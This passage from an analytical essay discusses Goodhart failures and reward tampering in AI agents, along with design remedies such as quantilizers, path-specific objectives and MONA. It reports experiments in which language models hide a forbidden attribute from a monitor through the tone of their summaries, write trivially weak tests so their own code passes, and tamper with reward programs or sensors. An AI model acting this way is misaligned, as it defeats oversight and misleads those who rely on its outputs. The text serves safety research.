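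Shrinkage can fail badly if the designer is wrong about where the errors are. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that predicts past outcomes with arbitrarily high accuracy, but whose top-ranked treatment has a large predicted benefit and no actual benefit. Testing the model on separate past data doesn't reveal the problem, because the model is wrong mainly about treatments that were rare in the data. Choosing the treatment with the best prediction selects one of these.

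This is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves into a region where the score no longer tracks the goal. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2015) responds by optimizing less hard. The designer supplies a base distribution of normally safe actions, such as those a person might take. The agent ranks these actions by its usual score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the guarantee. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution if it picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%.

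The proof is short. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm that the score overlooks. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the distribution can make an action at most $1/q$ times as likely, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

For example, suppose 10,000 equally likely plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top-scoring plan does hidden harm worth 1,000, and the others do none.

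| How the agent chooses | Average score | Expected hidden harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| At random from the top 10% | 95 | 1 | 94 |
| At random from the top 1% | 99.5 | 10 | 89.5 |
| The plan with the highest score | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The quantilizer uses the same scores as the maximizer, and the designer doesn't need to know which plan is harmful. This is close to a counterexample to the claim about other Goodhart effects, but the quantilizer only limits the expected harm and doesn't eliminate it. In the table, it still chooses the harmful plan once in 1,000 or once in 100 attempts.

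The limit also applies to good plans. If the base distribution produces a brilliant plan once in a million tries, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% will choose it at most once in 10,000. According to MIRI, no other strategy does better under the same limit on expected harm, so the guarantee can't be kept without this loss. Quantilizing also takes more computation, since choosing from the top 1% typically means generating about 100 candidates for each action. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives this as the reason to doubt that the approach would be competitive.

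The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If it quantilizes five decisions separately, using the top 10% each time, a sequence of actions can become $10^5$ times as likely as under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* adds that nobody has a general way to find a trustworthy base distribution, and that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself. TI-ignoring agents are similarly indifferent to whether they keep their design. MIRI is somewhat more hopeful about quantilizers, because a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is rare in the base distribution.

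Quantilization can also limit tampering. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward passes a threshold, and settles in one of them at random. If 95 of the listed states are good and 5 are listed only because their observed rewards are corrupted, the agent has a 95% chance of settling in a good state, whereas a maximizer may choose a corrupted one. The paper proves that the quantilizing agent's average loss is close to zero when corrupted states are a small enough share of all states.

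This makes sense if tampering is itself an unusual action with an extreme score. *Embedded Agency* suggests that wireheading might count as extremal for that reason, or as causal because it breaks the link between the reward and the desired behaviour. The paper leaves open whether wireheading is instead a fifth type.

Developers of language models face a simpler version of the problem when they generate $n$ answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which pushing this selection too far inevitably makes the answers worse. It also presents a method for finding how hard to optimize, which clearly outperforms always taking the top answer and doesn't require changing the reward model. But the best setting depends on where true quality starts to fall, and developers can't find that point from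 the reward model's scores alone.

### Ignoring effects through a named variable

Causal Goodhart comes from intervening in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. The designs that remove the incentive to tamper are instances of a more general approach to this problem. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts with "delicate" variables, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs or the price of an asset might be delicate.

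Their agent predicts the consequences of each action as though the delicate variables would develop the way they would have after some default action $\bar a$. If $Z$ stands for those variables, the agent chooses the $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\big],$$

where $U$ is the usual total reward. The action still affects $U$ in other ways, but no path from the action to $U$ passes through $Z$. By the theorem on causal influence diagrams, the agent has no incentive to control $Z$.

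In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent evaluates its plans as though the person would stay on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short way, because it responds to where the person is now.

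Nobody was tampering with a reward here. The design removes a harmful incentive but leaves the reward function as badly specified as before, with no penalty for pushing people into rivers. The current-reward-function agent does the same for its own settings, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that the resemblance is exact. That agent treats the reward function as delicate and holds it at its present value. Counterfactual rewards use a default policy to predict what the function would have been. Decoupled approval uses a second, independent draw from the agent's own policy.

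The technique only prevents harm that the agent has an incentive to cause. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated users' preferences as delicate in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommendations remained about as accurate, and the preferences changed more slowly. They still changed, though, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect. The method is safe only for stable variables, meaning those rarely harmed as a side effect. The same condition applies to the tampering designs.

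The designer also has to name the variables, draw a correct causal graph and predict what would have happened by default. Experiments usually can't measure these effects over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Deciding which variables are delicate is partly an ethical question.

Some causal Goodhart effects call for the opposite treatment, because the agent needs to predict its effect on a variable correctly instead of ignoring it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills will slow the wind and make the model wrong. A planner who treated wind speed as delicate and ignored the windmills' effect on it would make exactly this mistake and build too many. *Embedded Agency* has a simpler case, in which someone carries an umbrella to try to make it rain. An agent avoids that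 error by understanding the world well enough to get its counterfactuals right, rather than by having an incentive removed.

Path-specific objectives remove only the part of causal Goodhart in which an agent gains by influencing something it should leave alone. That part includes tampering with the reward function, pushing people into rivers and manipulating markets. The claim that no comparable design works outside tampering is therefore false for a substantial part of causal Goodhart.

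### Optimizing one step at a time

A more recent design reduces several kinds of failure at once. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, introduced the combination of a short horizon and an overseer's far-sighted approval that Heath later tested. At step $i$ the agent chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add the rewards that the agent goes on to receive. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but only one whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

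The main theorem again relies on paths in a causal influence diagram. When an ordinary agent chooses $a_i$, it may have an incentive to control every later state and reward, because they all contribute to its objective. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state and rewards that immediately result from $a_i$, because later rewards aren't part of its objective at that step. No path from the action through a later state reaches anything it maximizes, so it has no incentive to set up a trick now that would increase later rewards, even if the overseer could never detect it.

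Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, thorough or not, and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its observed reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, more careful tests. The model trained with MONA had lower observed reward but wrote better code. The ordinary model's strategy was at least close to tampering, because the model was helping to set the standard for its own work.

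In the most relevant setting, a language model summarized loan applications and decided on each from its summary alone. It was not supposed to use one of the applicant's personal attributes, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. In the invented data, that attribute matched the rewarded decision every time, while the permitted financial information matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the attribute through the tone of its summaries, and its decisions became more accurate than the permitted information allowed. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without the attribute. Changing only the attribute in the applications made the ordinarily trained model much less accurate but didn't affect the MONA model.

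One run suggests that hiding the attribute from a monitor is not a form of input tampering. The researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning the attribute. The ordinary model still conveyed it through tone. The researchers think it was disinclined to mention the attribute openly even before training. A reward for accuracy drove the behaviour. It favoured using forbidden information, which makes it badly specified rather than corrupted.

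The remaining setting was the grid in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. The agent learned to block the camera when trained with a longer horizon, but with a horizon of one step it pushed a single block into the hole and stopped. MONA therefore prevented both a clear case of tampering and a clear case of a different Goodhart effect. In both language-model settings, the two training methods used the same rewards, so the proxy stayed fixed. The grid provides less clear evidence that the proxy stayed fixed, because the approval came from a policy that already did the task without cheating.

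MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. A model that has to pass known tests can write code that recognizes each test and returns a stored answer, and a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept these limits and recommend making steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately.

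Approval has to depend on whether a step *seems* good beforehand, not on how it turns out. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and its result served as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey the attribute to the frozen copy through tone, just as it had to its later self. At the extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole task and reports the final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

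The main drawback is that the agent gives up strategies that no overseer would understand, including good ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn such a move. It can still do more than imitate the overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent gets at least as much expected reward as the expert.

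They also caution that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent might take the first step of a hack by accident and then benefit from the rest. A longer horizon doesn't reliably increase an agent's total reward. In one small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

### Other agents' incentives

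Adversarial Goodhart is harder to remove because the incentive belongs to another agent. Suppose a government pays 10 for a dead cobra and breeding one costs 4. A breeder makes a profit of 6 per cobra however the government evaluates its policies. If the government predicts the breeding, it can cancel the bounty, but then it has stopped using dead cobras as a measure.

Choosing less predictably reduces the gain from cheating but doesn't remove it. An employer who always hires the top scorer of 200 applicants gives everyone a strong reason to cheat on the test. If the employer instead picks at random from the top 20, which is called quantilization, a cheat with a perfect score has only a 1 in 20 chance of getting the job. But if the job is worth 1,000 and cheating costs 10, cheating is still worthwhile, because the expected gain is 50. And if 20 people cheat, they may fill the whole top 20.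 The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that its base distribution is safe, but applicants who know how the employer chooses can change that distribution.

Some rules do remove another agent's incentive to game the measure. In a sealed auction where the winner pays their own bid, a buyer who values a painting at 100 has a reason to bid less. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, the buyer does best to bid 100, because a lower bid can't reduce the price they pay and may lose them the painting. The seller still gives the painting to the highest bidder, so the measure and its use are the same and only the price rule has changed. The result assumes that buyers know what the painting is worth to them and don't collude.

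So a design can sometimes remove an adversarial effect while the measure stays fixed. But the auction works because the seller controls the payment and knows roughly what the buyers want. There seems to be no general method for an adversary whose aims are unknown. *Embedded Agency* warns that such adversaries can arise inside an agent. A search through enough programs may find one that pursues its own aim and behaves well only until someone deploys it. Changing how the outer agent evaluates its options doesn't change that program's aim.

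### Knowing how the proxy errs

These remedies differ in what they achieve and in what the designer has to know.

| Failure | Change of design | What it achieves | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Shrink noisy scores | Removes systematic disappointment, but not all loss from noise | The size of the noise in each score |
| Extremal | Choose at random from the best of a trusted distribution | Limits expected harm | A distribution that is safe on average |
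| Causal | Ignore effects through a named variable | Removes the incentive to influence that variable | The variable, and what it would do by default |
| Multi-step hacks | Optimize one step at a time | Removes the incentive to set up later rewards | An overseer who can tell which steps are useful |
| Adversarial | Change what other agents gain | Sometimes removes their incentive to mislead | What the other agents want |
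| Reward-function tampering | Score the future with the present function, ignoring later changes | Removes the incentive to change the function | Access to the function, and three assumptions about it |

The premise that other Goodhart effects can't be removed in the same way is false as a universal claim, but a weaker version is more plausible. A designer can remove reward-function tampering without knowing how the reward function misjudges outcomes, whereas shrinkage is useless without some knowledge of those errors. Quantilizers need less knowledge, since the limit of 10 or 100 times holds for any hidden harm, but they leave some harm in place and make the agent worse at its task.

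Reward-function tampering is easier to remove partly because the agent can usually query its reward function at will, so it can use the original function to judge a plan to rewrite it. This requires only the proxy, which the designer already has. In the other effects, the score departs from the true goal, which nobody has as a program. *Embedded Agency* notes that none of these problems would arise if a system directly optimized what people wanted.

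This contrast doesn't extend to all tampering, because the other designs depend on knowledge of the proxy's errors. Belief-based rewards require the designer to know how the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs, and direct learning requires the designer to know how pressure distorts what people say. Decoupled approval assumes that tampering affects feedback about all actions equally.

Keeping a copy of the original standard can also help where there is no reward program. Suppose a head teacher judges teachers by their pupils' marks, and a teacher alters the register. If the head teacher uses a copy made before the alteration, the teacher gains nothing by it, although the marks are still as poor a measure of learning as before. The copy wouldn't help against a teacher who drills pupils in test technique, because those marks were already inflated when they entered the register.

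## Does a separate remedy make a separate category?

A copy of the register protects a head teacher from a teacher who alters marks, but not from one who drills pupils in test technique. The last premise of the removability argument implies that this difference in remedy puts the two failures in separate categories. They can also be separated by mechanism, since one teacher changes a record and the other changes what pupils do in an exam. They differ in formal structure too, because altering marks affects the measure without going through the pupils, whereas drilling works only through them.

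Remedies alone are a poor guide to categories because they don't match failures one to one. A designer can stop reward-function tampering by having the agent score the future with its present reward function, or by having it learn about a hidden intended reward. Few people would conclude that reward-function tampering is therefore two different failures. MONA, a method that optimizes one step at a time, prevents many multi-step tricks, including both tampering and gaming, but doesn't prevent single-step ones. If a separate remedy made a separate category, multi-step tricks would be a category containing some tampering and some gaming.

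Some remedies also work for both gaming and tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* applies one of them, quantilization, to corrupt rewards. In the simplest setting, good states are plentiful and the agent can stay in any state. If at most 0.1% of the states have corrupt rewards, the agent's long-run average true reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is the same whether a bug, a faulty sensor or a hijacked reward channel corrupts the rewards. If a separate remedy puts tampering in a different category from gaming, a shared remedy should presumably put them in the same category, which contradicts the first conclusion.

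We learn more from a remedy if we know how it works and what it does not affect. Switching off an agent stops its tampering, but also everything else it does, so we learn nothing specific about tampering. The TI-ignoring current-reward-function design stops reward-function tampering but lets gaming continue. Tampering therefore depends on a causal path that the design cuts and that gaming does not depend on.

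This is good evidence that the mechanisms differ. But the path was already in the causal diagram, so a designer could have found the difference without building the agent. The premise is more plausible if it means that two failures differ in kind when one depends on a causal path that the other doesn't need. A remedy is then just one way to check whether they differ.

Psychiatrists have tried to infer categories from remedies. Around 1960, Donald Klein and Max Fink gave imipramine, a new antidepressant, to patients at a New York hospital. One patient had been running to the nurses several times a day, saying he was dying. After some weeks on the drug he stopped, although he was still anxious the rest of the time (Callard, 2016, *The Intimate Geographies of Panic Disorder*). Klein concluded that panic and chronic anxiety were different conditions, and in 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's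 diagnostic manual made panic disorder a separate diagnosis. Later drug trials undermined the inference. Doctors first thought that benzodiazepines, a class of tranquillizer, didn't help with panic, but stronger ones turned out to work (Nutt, 2026, *Medicines for Anxiety*). Newer antidepressants now treat both conditions. Gorman, Kent and Coplan (2002), in *Current and Emerging Therapeutics of Anxiety and Stress Disorders*, write that one might now infer from drug response that these disorders are variants of each other, but they consider that an oversimplification too. According to Nutt, psychiatrists now generally accept Klein's division, but it no longer rests on drug response alone. Klein also cited a 1967 study in which infusions of lactate brought on attacks in people prone to panic but rarely in anyone else.

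The remedy for tampering has already found another use. Path-specific objectives use the same method as the tampering designs to stop an agent from pushing someone into a river. Everitt and colleagues had expected their two main techniques to be "useful far beyond just reward tampering". One uses the present version of a variable, and the other uses a hidden variable that the agent can't influence. Neither requires the variable to have anything to do with reward. If tampering were a category only because it had its own remedy, it would have stopped being one when someone found another use for the remedy, even though nothing about tampering had changed.

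### Tampering as causal Goodhart

Krakovna and Kumar accept that tampering has its own kind of remedy but classify it under an existing Goodhart effect. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* starts with three descriptions of an agent's objective. The ideal specification describes perfectly what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer states, and the revealed specification is the objective one would infer from the agent's behaviour. The paper adds a model specification, which is the best proxy available in the chosen formalism, such as the best reward function definable over a game's variables, and an implementation specification, which is the code that runs. Each gap between neighbouring descriptions has its own typical problems.

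| Gap | Typical problem | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism can't fully express what the designer wants | Regressional |
| Model to design | Gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | Tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | Failures of robustness, such as unsafe exploration | None |

The boat race belongs in the gap between model and design. The program gave points for hitting blocks, as the designers had specified, but they could have specified a better reward in the same game. Following the track is only a local maximum of the reward they chose, because small departures lower the score but going round in circles raises it. Krakovna and Kumar call this extremal because the reward function no longer matches the goal outside the situations the designers had in mind. Side effects are extremal for a slightly different reason.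 If a reward function ignores whether a vase breaks, many outcomes get the maximum reward, and most of them are not what the designer wants.

In the grid with rocks and diamonds, suppose the program starts with the correct settings. The tiles that hold them aren't part of the design, so an agent that uses them exploits a flaw in the implementation. Krakovna and Kumar represent tampering with the graph

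$$U^*\to U\leftarrow W,$$

where $U^*$ is the true objective, $U$ is the proxy and $W$ is something else that affects the proxy. Delivering diamonds raises $U$ through $U^*$. Changing the settings, which are an example of $W$, raises $U$ and leaves $U^*$ as it was. $W$ could also be the feedback from which an agent learns its reward function, the way its sensors relate to the world, or the status of a shutdown button.

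Krakovna and Kumar also match remedies to the gaps. For problems in the design, designers make the agent take the proxy less literally, for instance by quantilizing, avoiding extrapolation or penalizing side effects. For tampering, they change the causal graph, for instance with approval direction or counterfactual variables. This is close to the observation behind the removability argument, but Krakovna and Kumar treat changing the graph as the natural remedy for a causal problem and see no need for a new category.

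They are unsure about parts of the mapping. A badly chosen formalism can systematically depart from the designer's wishes, which would produce extremal effects in the gap they call regressional. Adversarial effects could occur almost anywhere, since an adversary can exploit any difference between $U^*$ and $U$. If training produces a system with its own aims, this is a robustness problem from the main agent's point of view, but specifying the new system's objective can involve any of the four Goodhart effects. They don't express similar doubts about tampering.

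Tampering's place in the mapping is also open to question, because it depends on how one describes the design. If the design is "maximize whatever number this program returns", an agent that rewrites the program is following the design. The mistake is then in the design, which is where Krakovna and Kumar put gaming. Demski describes a standard reinforcement learner as maximizing the function in the utility module, which supports this interpretation. Feedback tampering is also hard to classify as a gap between design and code, because persuading a supervisor doesn't require a software bug. If persuasion changes what the supervisor wants, the graph may also need an arrow from $W$ to $U^*$.

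The graph doesn't clearly separate tampering from gaming either. In the boat race, the boat hits blocks by following the track, but also by going in circles. Circling is therefore a $W$ that raises the score without helping to finish the race. In tampering, however, $W$ is part of the process that produces the score.

Someone who thinks tampering is distinct could therefore reply that, even if it is causal Goodhart, it is a recognizable subtype in which the agent acts on the scoring process itself. A planner whose windmills slow the wind has misjudged the effects of an intervention without touching any scoring process, so that failure belongs in a different part of causal Goodhart.

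One way to identify reward-function tampering is to rescore the agent's behavior with a clean copy of the scoring program. The score would change if the agent had altered the program to reward rocks, but not if the program had rewarded rocks by mistake from the start and the agent had delivered them. This test separates reward-function tampering from gaming without using the designer's true objective, although someone has to decide which version of the program is clean.

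Input tampering is harder to classify this way, because a clean copy of the program also counts fake diamonds unless its camera is clean. So the classification depends on whether the camera is considered part of the scoring process.

### One corruption function for every failure

A more formal objection is that a single model covers misspecification and tampering alike. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* defines a corrupt-reward decision process, which has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ for each state $s$ and a corruption function $C$ that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

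$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

Suppose a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, giving it the maximum reward of 1. Then $C_s$ returns 1 for every true reward when $s$ is the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in all other states. In the boat race, $C_s$ turns a true reward of 0 into a high one in the lagoon where the boat circles. An agent that hijacks its reward channel also reaches states where $C_s$ has this effect. The paper aims to unify these errors and calls the source of the corruption "unimportant" in this model.

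The model also shows how little an agent can learn about corruption from its rewards alone. For any world, there is a mirror image in which the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption compensates, so that the agent observes the same rewards. Whatever the agent does, its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so if it gets 0.9 in one, it gets 0.1 in the other. The robot might decide that the shower's reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but for all it can tell, the reward for cakes is corrupt and the one for showering is correct. Without further assumptions, it can't tell an accurate reward from a corrupt one, let alone tampering from misspecification.

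Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, likewise call short-circuiting a reward signal "a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law", which suggests a difference of degree. They use a single measure for all misalignment, the expected difference between the agent's utility function and the human's, but they still sort failures by source and look for ways to remove each one.

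A model that omits a difference doesn't show that there is none. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" notes that the corrupt-reward model could have been defined by listing a true and an observed reward function, with $C$ as whatever accounts for the discrepancy. Such a $C$ exists for any pair of reward functions, so the fact that both tampering and misspecification fit the model is very weak evidence that they are alike.

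The difference partly reappears when the same paper adds decoupled feedback, which lets the agent observe rewards for states other than the one it is in. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which corrupts the rewards the agent observes there. If the agent observes in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, those values must be correct. A standard agent, which observes each state's reward only while it is in that state, would see the same two numbers but couldn't rule out that both states were worth 0 or that both were worth 1.

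If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by taking a majority vote of reports from more than $2q$ states. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough, because at least three are accurate. One report from a state that the designers have made safe is also enough. The cleaning robot could learn in the kitchen that showering isn't part of its job.

This works because a broken sensor affects what the agent observes in a particular place, whatever the report is about. The errors of a misspecified rule depend instead on what is being evaluated. A rule that gives points for hitting blocks overrates the lagoon wherever the agent consults it, so a majority vote would confirm the mistake. The paper therefore suggests analysing human misjudgments under different assumptions. Adding the agent's location to the model restores a structural difference between sensor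 corruption and misspecification.

The difference is less clear for some kinds of tampering. If an agent permanently rewrites its reward program, the corruption may persist in every state it later visits. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent can always return to any state. If an agent persuades its supervisor that one particular action is good, the error depends on both what the agent has done and what the supervisor is judging. Decoupled approval also fails under this kind of selective corruption.

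### Labelling the reward function

The corrupt-reward model does not specify where an error comes from. A related objection is that identifying reward-function tampering requires labelling part of the world as a reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can't identify such tampering from an ordinary decision process's states, actions and rewards alone, because the process has no such label.

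If hitting certain targets on a pinball machine doubles the value of others, a good player hits those targets first. One could build a game with the same states, actions and rewards as the grid with rocks and diamonds, but with the two settings tiles as legitimate bonus targets. The best strategy would be the same in both, but it would be tampering only in the grid.

Classifying something as input tampering also requires someone to specify which features of the world matter for the task. A camera with a picture taped to its lens still shows whatever is in front of it, so without that specification the picture doesn't count as tampering.

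Other Goodhart effects need labels too, so the need for these labels counts less heavily against treating tampering as a separate category. One can't identify gaming from the list of states and observed rewards either, because the list doesn't include the designer's true goal. Identifying any Goodhart effect requires knowing the goal as well as the proxy. Identifying tampering also requires knowing which variables belong to the scoring process and how the agent may affect them.

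A category can also be real even if it depends on people's intentions. A banknote is counterfeit because of who printed it, so even a physically perfect copy is counterfeit. But because tampering depends on designers' intentions, it is not a natural division that one could discover by studying only an agent's behaviour and rewards. Two designers with different views about which influences are legitimate could disagree about whether an agent had tampered, even if neither was mistaken about what it did.

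Everitt and colleagues themselves describe input tampering as a variety of gaming, and this is the most damaging classification for the removability argument. The reward function is usually a program that one can query with any input. The process that turns the state of the world into that input is much harder to query, because one would need to supply a whole state of the world. Belief-based rewards therefore need a reward function that recognizes success better, while a current-reward-function agent can keep the function it has. The remedy for input tampering has more in common with the remedy for gaming than with the remedy for tampering with the reward function.

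Krakovna and Kumar classify input tampering differently by including the way sensors relate to the world among the examples of $W$. If input tampering is gaming and gaming is extremal, input tampering can't also belong to a purely causal category. A narrower definition of "gaming" makes the terminology consistent, but input tampering still resembles reward-function tampering in mechanism and gaming in remedy.

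### What each side can accept

Someone who thinks tampering is a fifth Goodhart effect can point out that the original four don't form a consistent set. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about Garrabrant's original list, observes that some of them have statistical definitions while the adversarial effect involves agents. It is hard to show that categories defined in such different terms don't overlap. The post also questions whether the regressional effect belongs on the list. If height helps in basketball, a seven-foot player is still better on average than one who is six foot three, so height is still a useful measure. If Goodhart's law requires a measure to stop being useful, tampering is a clearer example than regressional error, because rewriting the reward function can destroy the measure entirely.

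But the same looseness makes it hard to defend a fifth effect as separate. The post suggests that wireheading might be adversarial Goodhart in which the agent controls enough of the reporting that deceiving its principal is easier than achieving the goal. It raises the question of whether this really differs from the case of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, whose executives received bonuses for high reported earnings and inflated the reports. In a reply, Manheim argues that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Whether tampering counts as adversarial or causal would then depend on whether one classifies it by whose goals conflict or by how the damage happens.

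Treating tampering as a fifth effect also requires defining the proxy narrowly. If the proxy is only the rule for valuing rocks and diamonds, an agent that changes the settings replaces the proxy, which doesn't happen in the other four effects. On Manheim and Garrabrant's wider definition, the proxy stays the same and the agent has found a state that the proxy scores too highly. Tampering is then an ordinary case of their causal effect, or perhaps their extremal one.

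Both sides can more easily accept tampering as a subtype of causal Goodhart. Krakovna and Kumar can keep it in that category and still recognize that acting on the scoring process differs from other interventions. Defenders of the removability argument can still hold that the mechanism is different, at least for reward-function tampering, but they have to give up the claim that the remedy proves it. Treating tampering as a subtype is also compatible with the evidence that gaming and tampering share a cause in trained models, because one cause can work through two mechanisms.

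Someone who prefers a single corruption function can still accept the division for engineering purposes. A designer who has found an unwanted high reward needs to know whether a clean copy of the reward program would also have given it. If so, protecting the program won't help, and the designer has to look at the inputs or improve the rule. If not, the designer can try to remove the agent's incentive to change the program before working on the rule. Krakovna is an author of the corrupt-reward paper, the mapping onto Goodhart's law and the later paper on tampering designs, which suggests that these classifications serve different purposes and are compatible.
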